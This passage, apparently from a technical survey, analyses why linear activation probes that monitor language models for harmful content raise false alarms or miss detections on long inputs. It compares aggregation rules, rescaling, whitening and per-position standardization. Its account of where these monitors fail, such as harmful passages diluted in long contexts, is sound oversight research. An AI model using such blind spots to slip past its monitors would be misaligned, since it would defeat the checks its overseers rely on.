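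The per-run false-alarm rate therefore rises with length even if the activation statistics never change. Suppose benign token scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution at every position. A 1% false-alarm rate on 100-token runs then requires a threshold of 3.72. The same threshold would raise an alarm on practically every 900,000-token run, and restoring the 1% rate would require raising it to 5.59. Real scores are correlated, so false alarms accumulate more slowly.

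The formula also gives a rough interpretation of the Gemini results. If a short benign prompt triggers MultiMax with probability 1.12%, about 153 independent short prompts would match the 82% rate of a long one. The equivalent number is 14 for the exponential moving average and about two for the selected probe. A 900,000-token prompt has room for at least 90 prompts of under 10,000 tokens, so accumulation alone could plausibly explain even MultiMax's false alarms. However, the added code may also score differently from the original requests, so this doesn't show that accumulation caused them.

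Kramár and colleagues also set thresholds after reducing the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, which favours higher thresholds. The 20-head MultiMax probe then raised false alarms on 23% of long benign prompts, down from 82%, and missed only 0.9% of long attacks. The attention probe missed 92% of them, and the mean-pooled probe missed all of them. The new weighting may also have changed which of the 100 trained copies the researchers kept. Much of MultiMax's problem therefore seems to be a threshold set too low, which recalibrating on the maxima of long runs can correct. For the averaging probes, a higher threshold makes things worse, and a lower one helps only if the harmful passage still moves the average noticeably.

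A high per-run rate can have causes other than accumulation across chunks. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tests text classifiers for detecting injected instructions in contracts, most of them on 512-token chunks. A contract counted as flagged if any chunk scored above 0.5. One classifier flagged 92% of 683 contracts, but it also flagged nearly every excerpt of 24 tokens or more, so it did not need many chunks to reach that rate.

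### Short windows and training on long prompts

The rolling-window probe averages enough tokens to smooth out isolated high scores, but few enough that a harmful passage can fill the window. Suppose benign token scores are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2. A single token exceeds the threshold 2.3% of the time, so the maximum over 900,000 tokens is practically certain to exceed it. The average of ten tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.32 and exceeds 2 about 1.3 times in ten billion. The chance that any window in the run triggers a false alarm is at most the number of windows times this probability, or about 0.01%, even though the windows overlap. If harmful scores have mean 3 and the same standard deviation, a window of ten harmful tokens still triggers the alarm 99.9% of the time. Neighbouring tokens in real text are correlated, so the actual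 benefit is smaller.

Another probe came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The final probe also takes maxima over tokens, and it had 1.72% false alarms and 4.76% misses on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short-context data, but the design search used error rates on some long prompts as feedback. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a design developed only on short prompts will generalize to long ones.

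Training an attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones reduced its miss rate from 88% to 1.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.17%. Attention probes can therefore handle long inputs if they are trained on them, but this training takes 22 times the resources. A single prompt can have a million activations, and the full set of training activations does not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the training program has to keep moving data in and out.

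The long-trained probe had a combined test error of 2.38% across short, long, multi-turn and adversarial prompts, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. A suitable aggregation rule thus recovered most of the benefit of training on long inputs without using any, at least on this task.

### Very short texts and other token positions

Probes can also fail on inputs that are shorter than usual. McKenzie and colleagues found high false-alarm rates on very short social media posts that lacked context, such as "What's the schedule?" Missing context seems a more likely cause than the number of tokens, because 2,940 of the 8,000 training samples were about 20 words long and the probe's accuracy on synthetic data did not depend noticeably on length. Length could still contribute, since an average over a few tokens is noisy and the unusual first positions make up more of a short text.

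Some monitors use a probe trained on the last token of each text and apply it throughout a sequence. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this approach by fitting directions for truthfulness and sentiment to last-token activations in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Scoring only the last token of held-out texts gave an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.983. When they applied the same direction to every relevant token and kept the maximum score, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept.

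Activations at intermediate tokens can have different class averages and a different spread from those at the last token, so the direction that best separates the classes at the end of a text may not do so earlier. The texts were short answers and excerpts of up to 120 words, so the mismatch doesn't require a long context. Taking the maximum over token scores may also cause part of the loss. Sadeghi and Becker did not test directions fitted to all token positions, so the result doesn't rule out scoring every token. When they refit the direction to mean activations and scored the mean, the AUROC was within 0.016 of the last-token AUROC in every case.

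### Separating position, aggregation and content

The experiments on Gemini do not show how much of the error came from changed activation statistics. Adding repositories to a request moves some tokens to later positions, gives the aggregation rule more scores to combine, and adds a lot of code. The large differences between probes on the same prompts are good evidence that aggregation matters. But Kramár and colleagues report error rates only for whole prompts, not token scores by position, so drift in those scores could have raised or lowered the error rates.

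A better control would place the same passage at different depths of neutral text. *LongGuard* does this for guardrail models, inserting safe and unsafe passages at five depths in Wikipedia text that no guardrail model flagged. As the inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe passages that the models caught fell from 76% to 25%. In a control that repeated the unsafe passage, that share fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution thus lowered detection more than length did, though length also had an effect.

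The same control would be more informative for probes, because they produce a score for every token. In a model with a causal mask, text that comes after a passage can't change the passage's activations. This allows two separate tests:

- Put the passage first and add more and more neutral text after it. The passage's token scores stay the same, so any change in the combined score comes from the aggregation rule and the scores of the added text.
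- Put the passage last and add the neutral text before it. Comparing the passage's own token scores, without aggregation, measures the combined effect of its position and the preceding text.

Repeating the second test with prose, code and random tokens would help separate the effect of position from that of content, since an effect of position should appear with all three. Using both benign and harmful passages would show whether the false alarm rate or the detection rate changes. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests at the start and end of their long prompts, but their published miss rates combine all placements. If a passage's token scores are the same at every depth, normalizing the activations won't fix the errors on long inputs, and the aggregation rule or the threshold has to change instead.

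## Do layer-norm-aware probes and whitening remove the shift?

If a passage's own token scores change as the passage moves deeper into a sequence, the simplest response is to transform the activations to remove the effect of position. Layer-norm-aware probing removes drift in the activation vector's norm but not in its direction. Whitening is a single fixed linear map, so it removes no drift from an already trained probe, although training on whitened activations can produce a different weight vector.

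### What rescaling cancels

For an activation h with d coordinates, RMSNorm computes

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / RMS(h)

LayerNorm (LN) subtracts the average coordinate first and divides by the standard deviation sd(h) instead.

Multiplying h by a positive constant c also multiplies RMS(h) and sd(h) by c, so the outputs of RMSNorm and LayerNorm stay the same, apart from a very slight error caused by the tiny constant that models add to the denominator. LayerNorm also cancels any number added equally to all coordinates, but that is only one direction out of several thousand.

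A layer-norm-aware probe computes w · RMSNorm(h) + b, or uses LN in place of RMSNorm. Some developers scale h to unit length instead. For a linear probe, this differs little from using RMSNorm. RMS(h) equals ‖h‖/√d, so RMSNorm without its gain returns the unit-length vector times √d, and the weights can absorb that constant.

The probe's weights can also absorb the learned gain γ, because w · (γ ⊙ u) = (γ ⊙ w) · u. The gain matters mainly during training, because training usually penalizes large weights. With v = γ ⊙ w, the penalty Σ wᵢ² becomes Σ vᵢ²/γᵢ², so including the gain discourages the probe from relying on coordinates where the gain is small. The gain is the same at every position, so it cannot correct drift by itself.

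The running example shows what rescaling can and can't do. The threshold is 2.33, early benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and early scores with the target behaviour have mean 3. We assume all early activations have the same length, so rescaling does not change the early scores.

| Late change in the activations | False alarms, raw | False alarms, rescaled | Detection, raw | Detection, rescaled |
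|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer, same direction (b = −2.5) | 6.4% | 1.0% | 93% | 75% |
| 20% longer, plus an offset that adds 0.5 to the score (b = 0) | 6.4% | 2.8% | 93% | 86% |
| Same length, with an offset that adds 0.5 to the score (b = 0) | 3.4% | 3.4% | 88% | 88% |
| 20% longer because of growth at right angles to w (b = 0) | 1.0% | 0.3% | 75% | 58% |

In both of the top two rows, the raw late score is 1.2 times the early score, plus 0.5. If the whole change comes from the activations' length, rescaling undoes it. If the 0.5 comes from a change in their direction, dividing by 1.2 still leaves an offset of 0.42, and the false-alarm rate only falls to 2.8%. Because the raw scores are the same in both cases, a developer has to measure the activations' length at each position to distinguish them.

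In the bottom row, rescaling creates a problem. A component unrelated to the probe grows, which leaves raw scores unchanged, but rescaling divides every score by 1.2. The probe then misses 42% of the target cases instead of 25%. Any component that makes up much of an activation's length can affect a rescaled probe in this way, whatever the probe is meant to detect.

### What the norm contains, and how much it varies

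Rescaling also discards any information about the text in the vector's length. Length seems to affect the model's own predictions much less than direction does. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) removed the few directions most closely tied to the predicted token and intervened on the rest, which covers over 99% of the dimensions. Halving that component at an early layer changed the output distribution by 0.047 nats of KL divergence, averaged over ten models. Randomly shuffling its coordinates and flipping their signs, which preserves its length, changed the output by 2.8 nats. Halving has a small effect partly because every later block rescales its input. Length still has some influence, because adding a block's output changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

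An activation's norm could help a probe even if it barely affects the next token. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) measured how well distance scores detect images from unfamiliar datasets, with and without scaling each image's vector to unit length. Scaling raised AUROC from 0.907 to 0.954 in one of four settings, which they attribute to a difference in typical vector length between the familiar and unfamiliar images. It lowered AUROC from 0.895 to 0.853 in another setting and hardly changed it in the other two. These are image encoders, but a similar comparison would be a reasonable check for language models before discarding the norm, with one probe trained on raw activations and another on rescaled ones, compared at matched positions.

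Rescaling helps more when activation lengths vary more. Guda measured a standard deviation of 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean length across seven models, using 40 short prompts that asked for answers of about one word. These prompts are so similar that they probably understate the variation in ordinary use. Aparin and Gaintseva measured 12.5% for tokens generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither study covers long agent runs. If late activations were 3% longer than early ones, rescaling would bring little benefit, because the false-alarm rate in the running example would rise only from 1% to 1.2% with b = 0, or to 1.4% with b = −2.5.

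The first token is the exception. In Llama-3.1-8B, its norm at layer 2 is 310 times that of other tokens, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. If a probe averages raw activations before scoring them, the first token accounts for 61% of the summed norms in a 200-token text and 0.3% in a 100,000-token one. The average therefore changes with text length even if every other activation keeps the same distribution. Rescaling all activations to the same norm before averaging cuts the first token's share to 1/N, where N is the number of tokens, and excluding the first token removes its effect. The same paper compares text-averaged activations across the layers of sixteen models. Only Gemma-3-12b departed from the common pattern, and dividing each token's activation by its norm before averaging made it match the others.

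Rescaling always leaves changes of direction in place. Song and Zhong found that the positional means follow smooth curves through about ten dimensions, and rescaling would remove only the part of that movement that changes the vector's length. It also cannot restore differences between long inputs whose activations have become nearly identical, as Li and colleagues' vanishing-variance experiment showed. There seem to be no published comparisons of raw and rescaled probes that report false-alarm rates by position.

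### Whitening is a change of coordinates

Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of a reference sample of activations, with all positions pooled. The eigendecomposition Σ = UΛUᵀ gives a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of U, and the variance λ_k along each, on the diagonal of Λ. Whitening rotates the centred activation onto those directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

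z = W(h − μ), with W = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ

The covariance of z is Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ Σ U Λ^(−1/2), which is the identity matrix. Any rotation of z also has identity covariance, so W is not unique.

The squared length of z is

‖z‖² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance between h and μ, which counts distance in standard deviations along each direction. It also leads to linear discriminant analysis, a classical way to choose a probe's weights. Suppose benign and harmful activations have means μ₀ and μ₁ and share the covariance Σ. Subtracting the squared distance to μ₁ from the squared distance to μ₀ and halving the result gives

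(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2)

The score is linear in h, with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). In whitened coordinates, the weight vector is the difference between the two class means.

Now take a probe with weights w that someone has already trained. If no eigenvalue is zero, W is invertible, and h = W⁻¹z + μ. Substituting this into the score gives

w · h + b = v · z + b′, with v = (W⁻¹)ᵀ w and b′ = b + w · μ

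The two sides are equal for every activation, so the same threshold gives the same false-alarm rate at each position as it did before whitening. The variance of the probe's score is also unchanged, because the whitened covariance at position t is WΣ_tWᵀ and vᵀWΣ_tWᵀv = wᵀΣ_tw. This argument does not apply to layer normalization, which divides each activation by a different number, something no single matrix can do.

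### How whitening changes the trained probe

Whitening can make a difference if it comes before training. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the usual objective, the average logistic loss plus a penalty κ‖w‖². In whitened coordinates, the same penalty is

κ Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

A direction with variance 100 can therefore add a given amount of spread to the scores for a hundredth of the penalty on a direction with variance 1. This pushes the probe toward high-variance directions, even if others separate the classes better relative to their spread. Training on whitened activations removes this effect by changing the penalty to κ Σ v_k². Without a penalty, logistic regression finds the same probe with or without whitening, as long as the classes overlap.

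Holstege and colleagues care about this because high-variance features are often spurious, meaning that they go along with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Their theorem covers a simple artificial case with labels y = ±1:

- The core feature has mean y and variance σ².
- The spurious feature is γ times a variable with mean a and variance σ², where a = ±1 has correlation r with y in training.
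- The remaining q coordinates are noise.

With more noise coordinates than the n training examples, the classifier that separates the whitened training data by the widest margin has weights that approach

core: (ζ − r²) / (ζ² − r²)

spurious: rσ² / (γ(ζ² − r²))

where ζ = 1 + σ². In their simulations, σ = 0.1, γ = 5, and a matches y in 90% of training examples, so r = 0.8. The core feature then contributes about 0.97 to the score of a typical positive example and the spurious one about 0.02. Making the spurious feature larger doesn't increase its contribution, since its weight shrinks by the same factor.

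The protection depends on the core feature having little noise. If σ = 1, the core feature's noise is as large as its signal, and the contributions become 0.40 and 0.24. The limiting weights are those of the best least-squares predictor on the training distribution, which uses the spurious feature to the extent that it reduces squared error on that distribution.

On real data, Holstege and colleagues fitted probes to the last layer of fine-tuned image and text models and reported worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and spurious attribute. The Waterbirds task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy there by 13.5 percentage points compared with raw activations, and by 23.6 points compared with scaling each coordinate to unit variance. It also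 improved accuracy significantly on CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender. The difference was not significant on MultiNLI, the only text benchmark. Its spurious attribute is a negation word, which may not correspond to a high-variance direction and may sometimes be needed for the right answer.

### Is position a spurious feature?

If the harmful examples in a training set are longer than the benign ones, late training tokens might be mostly harmful. A benign token late in a run would then resemble a landbird photographed over water, because its position, like the water, is associated with the other class. Training could put weight on whatever direction encodes position, which would cause false alarms on long benign runs. Whitening would reduce that weight if position accounts for a lot of the variance. The positional offsets that Song and Zhong measured make this plausible in GPT-2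 and less so in Llama 2.

Drift differs from the benchmarks in one important respect. The Waterbirds training set contains both backgrounds, whereas a training set of short texts contains no late positions at all. The pooled covariance is

Σ = average of Σ_t + covariance of μ_t across positions

and on short texts, the last term covers only the drift that occurs within them. A direction along which activations start to move at token 50,000 may have very low variance in the reference sample. Whitening then inflates it.

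Suppose the standard deviation along such a direction is 0.1 on short texts, and the late mean shifts by 0.5, which is 5 units after whitening. If benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the probe gives this whitened coordinate a weight of only 0.1, the average late score still rises by 0.5, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3.4%. Training on raw activations would penalize the equivalent weight 100 times as heavily. Whitening fitted to short texts could therefore make late drift worse. Including unlabelled long runs in the reference sample reduces the risk, because the covariance then includes the late movement.

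Holstege and colleagues recommend whitening partly because it requires no knowledge of the spurious attribute. This advantage matters little for position, since every token's position is known. A developer can balance benign and harmful examples within each range of positions, or exclude position-dependent directions. On Waterbirds, whitening also improved a probe they had trained on balanced groups, so whitening and balancing can be combined. But none of their experiments varied position, and better worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee a constant false-alarm rate at a strict threshold.

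### Shrinkage and truncation

Whitening divides each coordinate by √λ_k, so errors in the smallest eigenvalues have the largest effect. An eigenvalue of 0.000001 multiplies its coordinate by 1,000. Adding 0.01 to every eigenvalue before inverting limits that factor to 10, but leaves directions with small eigenvalues incompletely whitened. This is a basic form of shrinkage. Holstege and colleagues use a more elaborate version by Ledoit and Wolf, which keeps the estimated directions but adjusts each eigenvalue separately.

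The danger is greatest when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. In the theorem, let ψ = q/n. The noise in a new example's score then has variance

σ²(ζ − r²) / ((ζ² − r²)(ψ − 1))

With 1,000 training examples and the simulation's other settings, the standard deviation of that noise is about 0.10 with 2,000 noise coordinates but 0.99 with 1,010, as large as the signal. Holstege and colleagues saw the same failure in simulation, where whitening with the unadjusted covariance performed poorly when q equalled n and better when q was smaller or larger. On the real benchmarks, the unadjusted covariance and shrinkage did not differ significantly.

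Probe developers could easily run into this problem. McKenzie and colleagues trained on 8,000 samples, and the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model have 8,192 coordinates. Whitening with one averaged activation per sample would put the ratio of coordinates to samples very close to 1.

When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, training scores also become useless for choosing a threshold. Holstege and colleagues' proof shows that, with equal class sizes, the whitened classifier gives every training example a score of exactly +1 or −1. All benign training examples therefore get the same score, while the scores of new benign texts still vary.

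Truncation drops the smallest eigenvalues altogether. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) keeps enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, or 95% if the eigenvalues fall off slowly. In tests on detecting unfamiliar images with three pretrained encoders, this beat both full Mahalanobis distance and ordinary distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one of the larger gains, the false-positive rate at 95% detection fell from 37% to 30%.

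A truncated map is not invertible, so it can change an existing probe's scores by deleting part of w. Whether the deleted part matters depends on the task. In one of Ahnouch and Elaachak's settings, detecting unfamiliar images using only the smaller-variance directions gave an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.414 using the leading directions and 0.895 using all of them. In language models, Guda found that the direction of the predicted token lies about 84 to 86 degrees from the leading directions of variance. A developer who keeps only the top few dozen directions could therefore remove the signal as well as the noise.

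### Thresholds on the length of a whitened activation

Some detectors use no harmful training examples. They use ‖z‖ as the score and treat activations far from the benign mean as suspicious. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used this method to detect violations of company policies, such as limits on discounts. They estimated the whitening from the last-token activations of compliant examples only and kept the top 15 directions. They then chose the layer and the threshold using labelled examples of both compliance and violation.

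On the DynaBench benchmark, the paper's detector reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 78.4% on Qwen3-8B and 86.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes on Qwen3-8B reached 63.8%, or 44.7% with a separate probe for each policy category. Each category had only 100 generated examples, which favours a method with few parameters to fit.

A linear score drifts only if activations move along w, but ‖z‖ responds to movement in any retained direction. At position t, the average squared score of benign activations is

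E‖z‖² = trace(WΣ_tWᵀ) + ‖W(μ_t − μ)‖²

If 15 whitened coordinates are normally distributed and each mean moves by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to roughly 5%.

Rachmil and colleagues saw a threshold fail in this way when they moved from generated single-turn examples to real agent runs. On 25 compliant and 25 violating runs of an airline-booking agent, AUROC was 0.87, but F1 at the original threshold was only 0.67. A new threshold based on about 14 labelled runs raised F1 to 0.86. The largest calibration sample had 50 runs, the same as the test set, so calibration and test runs may overlap. Still, the result is consistent with a score that ranks runs well but has its threshold in the wrong place.

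A threshold calculated from theory can flag far more inputs than intended. If the d whitened coordinates were independent and normal, ‖z‖² would follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and a table would give the cutoff for any target false-alarm rate. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested this on 5,000 images and their captions, using an encoder with 768 dimensions. A threshold meant to flag 1% of inputs flagged 31% of the images and 33% of the captions.

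This happens because the lengths vary more than predicted. If the coordinates were normally distributed, the lengths would average 27.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7, which puts the 1% threshold near 29.4. The images' lengths averaged 27.4, close to the prediction, but their standard deviation was 3.9, so the threshold was only half a standard deviation above their mean.

Ahnouch and Elaachak trace the excess to a factor that varies from image to image and multiplies all the low-variance directions together. Before whitening, the 95 leading directions account for 66% of the squared length. Afterwards they account for 12%, so the other 673 dominate. If their shared factor has variance V, the variance of their squared length exceeds the normal value by a factor of

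1 + V(1 + 673/2)

A V of just 0.123 produces the 42-fold excess they measured. Individual coordinates still look almost normal, so checking them one by one doesn't reveal the problem. A linear score built from these directions would also produce only slightly more false alarms than intended, about 1.2% at a nominal 1%.

Replacing the theoretical distribution with an estimate from the measured lengths brought the rates back to 1.0% and 1.1%. Even so, a single 1% threshold flagged 3.65% of the images pointing away from the leading direction of variance and none of those aligned with it. Rates at early and late positions can differ in the same way even when the overall rate is 1%. These results come from image and caption encoders, so the exact error rates may not carry over to residual streams, but they are a good reason to set thresholds from observed scores.

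### One whitening for each band of positions

The invariance proof assumes a single map. With a separate mean μ_g and matrix W_g for each band g of positions, the score becomes

s = v · W_g(h − μ_g) + b

Within every band, benign scores now have mean b and variance ‖v‖² on the data used for fitting. Drift between bands disappears from both.

The closest published comparison divides texts by policy instead of position. Rachmil and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.84 by replacing one global whitening with a separate one for each of twelve categories. F1 was highest with four groups, at 0.82, compared with 0.67 with one, 0.76 with eight and 0.75 with twelve. False-alarm rates remained uneven. Among the larger categories, most were between 14% and 17%, but the rate for health-privacy rules was 41%. Whitening within each group to match covariances evidently did not equalize false-alarm rates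 on new text.

Whitening early and late positions separately also risks applying a linear probe's weights to the wrong features. Suppose the two directions with the largest variances have variances of 2.0 and 1.9 early in the sequence, and their order reverses later. If whitening orders directions by variance, the first two coordinates swap, and a weight meant for one feature applies to the other. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, so a weight may count in the wrong direction. Scores based on length don't have this problem, because swaps and sign changes don't affect length.

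The symmetric version, W_g = U_gΛ_g^(−1/2)U_gᵀ, avoids arbitrary swaps and signs by rotating back to the original coordinates. It still gives the probe a different weight vector, W_gᵀv, in each band. On the fitting data, benign scores have the same mean and variance in every band, but how well the probe separates harmful from benign text may vary by band. Each band also needs its own covariance matrix, which has 8.4 million distinct entries for 4,096-dimensional activations, even though two numbers per band describe a linear probe's drift in mean and variance.

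## Does standardizing activations at each position remove the shift?

A mean and a standard deviation for each band of positions are much easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. Standardizing a linear probe's score with them removes all drift in its mean and variance, provided the statistics come from benign runs. The shape of the score distribution can still change. If the behaviour that the probe targets becomes more common late in a run, standardizing with statistics from unlabelled runs also removes part of the signal.

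### Estimating the statistics

The procedure starts from long runs without labels, most of them benign.

1. Run the model on them and store the activations at the probe's layer.
2. Divide the positions into bands of doubling width: 1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on. Twenty bands cover just over a million tokens.
3. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate in each band.
4. Interpolate between neighbouring bands, so that the statistics change smoothly with position.
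5. For each new activation, subtract the mean for its position, divide by the standard deviation, and score the result.

When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, the first few distorted the statistics of later ones. Narrow early bands prevent this. Interpolation matters more in the wide late bands. Suppose the average benign score rises by 0.2 standard deviations from one end of a band to the other. Subtracting a single average leaves an error of up to 0.1 standard deviations at each end, so a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% varies between about 0.8% and 1.3% within the band.

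A probe trained on raw activations also needs its inputs in their original units. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the coordinate means and standard deviations on short benign texts, and μ_t and σ_t those at position t. The corrected activation is

h′ = μ₀ + σ₀ ⊙ (h − μ_t) / σ_t

with the division done coordinate by coordinate. The old weights and threshold then still apply.

### Standardizing every coordinate or only the score

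Subtracting the positional mean changes the alarm condition to w · (h − μ_t) + b > τ, which is the same as

s > τ + w · μ_t

For a fixed weight vector, centring thousands of coordinates is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold by w · μ_t. If the developer adds μ₀ back, the equivalent shift is w · (μ_t − μ₀). Centring can't change how the probe ranks two activations at the same position.

Dividing by the standard deviations also changes the effective weight on coordinate i to w_i/σ_{t,i}. Unless every standard deviation changes by the same factor, the effective weight vector changes direction. Suppose two coordinates have weights (1, 1) and early standard deviations of 1. If the second coordinate's standard deviation later doubles, its effective weight halves and the weight vector rotates by about 18 degrees. This rotation can help or hurt detection, depending on whether the extra variation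 is noise.

Standardization may not even equalize the variance of the score, because it ignores correlations between coordinates. Suppose the two coordinates are uncorrelated early on and have a correlation of 0.5 later. After standardization, the variance of the benign score is 2 early and 3 late. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold set for 1% false alarms early then gives 2.9% late.

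Standardizing the score avoids both problems. Let m_t and q_t be the mean and standard deviation of benign scores at position t, and m₀ and q₀ those on short texts. The system raises an alarm when

(s − m_t) / q_t > (τ − m₀) / q₀

In the running example, with m_t = 0.5 and q_t = 1.2, this gives the late threshold of 3.30 that brings the false-alarm rate back to 1%. The threshold depends on position and is calculated from two moments instead of a quantile.

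For a single linear probe, correcting the score is simpler and more exact than correcting the activation coordinates. Correcting the coordinates makes sense when many probes share a layer, since they can all use the same table, or when the developer plans to train new probes on the standardized activations. The two corrections differ more for probes that pass activations through a small neural network, because centring the input of such a probe isn't equivalent to moving its threshold.

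Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, similarly corrected scores that measure how uncertain a language model is about its output. They fitted a straight line to score against output length on unlabelled examples, then subtracted the line's prediction from each new score. Even measures that already averaged over tokens, such as perplexity, had a trend to remove. Subtracting the line corrects only the mean, so any change in spread with length remains.

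### Equal moments, unequal tails

The 1% in the running example depends on late scores having the same shape as early ones. Suppose instead that late benign scores follow an exponential distribution, shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its long right tail puts 3.6% of scores above the threshold of 2.33. The mirror image of that distribution has the same mean and variance but no scores above 1, so the probe would produce no false alarms but miss more of its targets.

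Stricter budgets make the mismatch worse. A threshold of 3.09 gives 0.1% false alarms for normally distributed scores but 1.7% for exponentially distributed ones, which is 17 times the budget. The shape of the score distribution could plausibly change in agent runs if, for example, a few runs end in long error logs that score unusually high. A developer can check for this by standardizing held-out benign runs and counting how many scores exceed the threshold in each band.

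Even a perfect 1% at every position doesn't stop false alarms from accumulating when a monitor takes the maximum over a run.

### Adaptive batch normalization

Computer-vision researchers have re-estimated normalization statistics for about a decade. Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which standardize each feature using a mean and variance recorded during training. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN), which replaces these statistics with ones computed from unlabelled images in the new domain and leaves the weights unchanged.

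They tested it on cloud detection with a model trained on images from one satellite. The overlap between predicted and actual cloud regions rose from 39% to 65% on images from a second satellite and from 15% to 30% on images from a third. On Office-31, a standard benchmark of object photographs, average accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, applied the idea to blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images. It lowered a ResNet-50 classifier's corruption error, a measure relative to an older model's errors, from 76.7% to 62.2%. With few images, they mixed the old and new means:

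mean = N/(N + n) × old mean + n/(N + n) × new mean

Here n is the number of new images and N sets how much weight the old mean gets. They mixed the variances the same way. The formula would suit late bands that contain few runs, but it would only partly correct the shift. With n = 8 and N = 32, it moves only a fifth of the way to the new statistics. In the running example, that lowers the late false-alarm rate from 6.4% to 4.5%.

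The benefit disappeared in models pretrained on 3.5 billion images. For the largest, re-estimation raised the error from 45.7% to 47.3%. A broadly trained network may already be robust to such changes, so a large language model may not show gains similar to the earlier ones.

Later work found conditions under which the method fails. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) studied streams in which neighbouring examples resemble each other, such as video from a car on a motorway. Statistics from a recent stretch of such a stream reflect its content as well as the recording conditions, so normalizing with them removes information the classifier needs. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that the method can fail catastrophically when the mix of classes changes. Both conditions apply to long runs, because neighbouring tokens are closely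 related and late positions may contain a different share of the target behaviour.

### A test on probes after model updates

Apparently no one has published a test that standardizes a probe's inputs by position and reports false alarms on long runs. In the closest experiment, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds for 1% false alarms, and then replaced the model with a related or newer version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 15%, while AUROC changed by less than 0.006.

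They first tested whether the benign scores' mean and standard deviation explained such changes. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then compared the resulting false-alarm rate with the real one. The two rates agreed within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the 63 combinations of model update and layer, against 73% when they matched only the mean. Many of the real rates had barely moved, however. Among the 22 that had moved more, matching both statistics worked in 17 and matching only the mean worked in 9. Correcting only the mean could therefore leave much of a probe's drift in place, and correcting both still fails in some cases.

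Shire and Kim then re-estimated each coordinate's mean and standard deviation on the new model, keeping the weights and threshold. When they used the probe's training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-alarm rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target across nine comparisons. With a pool that was 1% harmful, it was about 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. A purely benign pool did as badly. In eight of the nine comparisons, these repairs were worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

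The probe learned its weights and threshold on inputs centred between the two classes, and standardizing with a benign pool moves that centre. In the running example, with equal numbers of benign and harmful scores, the pooled mean is 1.5 and the pooled standard deviation is 1.80, so a threshold of 2.33 becomes (2.33 − 1.5) / 1.80 = 0.46 after standardization. If a developer keeps 0.46 but standardizes with the benign mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, 32% of benign scores exceed it.

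Benign reference runs can still be used, as long as the short texts used to estimate μ₀ and σ₀ have the same mix of classes as the long runs used to estimate μ_t and σ_t. Using only benign text for both meets this requirement.

### When the target behaviour grows over a run

That condition is hard to meet with unlabelled runs if the behaviour itself becomes more common with length. Suppose a share π of the reference runs show the behaviour at position t, and their scores are higher by δ on average. If both groups have standard deviation q, the pooled mean is higher than the benign mean by πδ, and the pooled variance is

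q² + π(1 − π)δ²

Standardization subtracts πδ as if it were harmless drift, then divides by a standard deviation that the target cases have inflated. The table shows the result for the running example with δ = 3 and q = 1, assuming nothing else changes between early and late positions.

| Share of late reference runs with the behaviour | Detection after subtracting the mean | Detection after full standardization |
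|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 1% | 74% | 70% |
| 5% | 70% | 53% |
| 20% | 53% | 11% |
| 38% | 32% | 1% |

Dividing by the inflated standard deviation harms detection more than subtracting the shifted mean does. False alarms fall along with detections, so counting false alarms would not reveal the problem. Among runs compared at the same position, the probe's ranking is the same as before, so a threshold set on benign runs could recover the lost detections.

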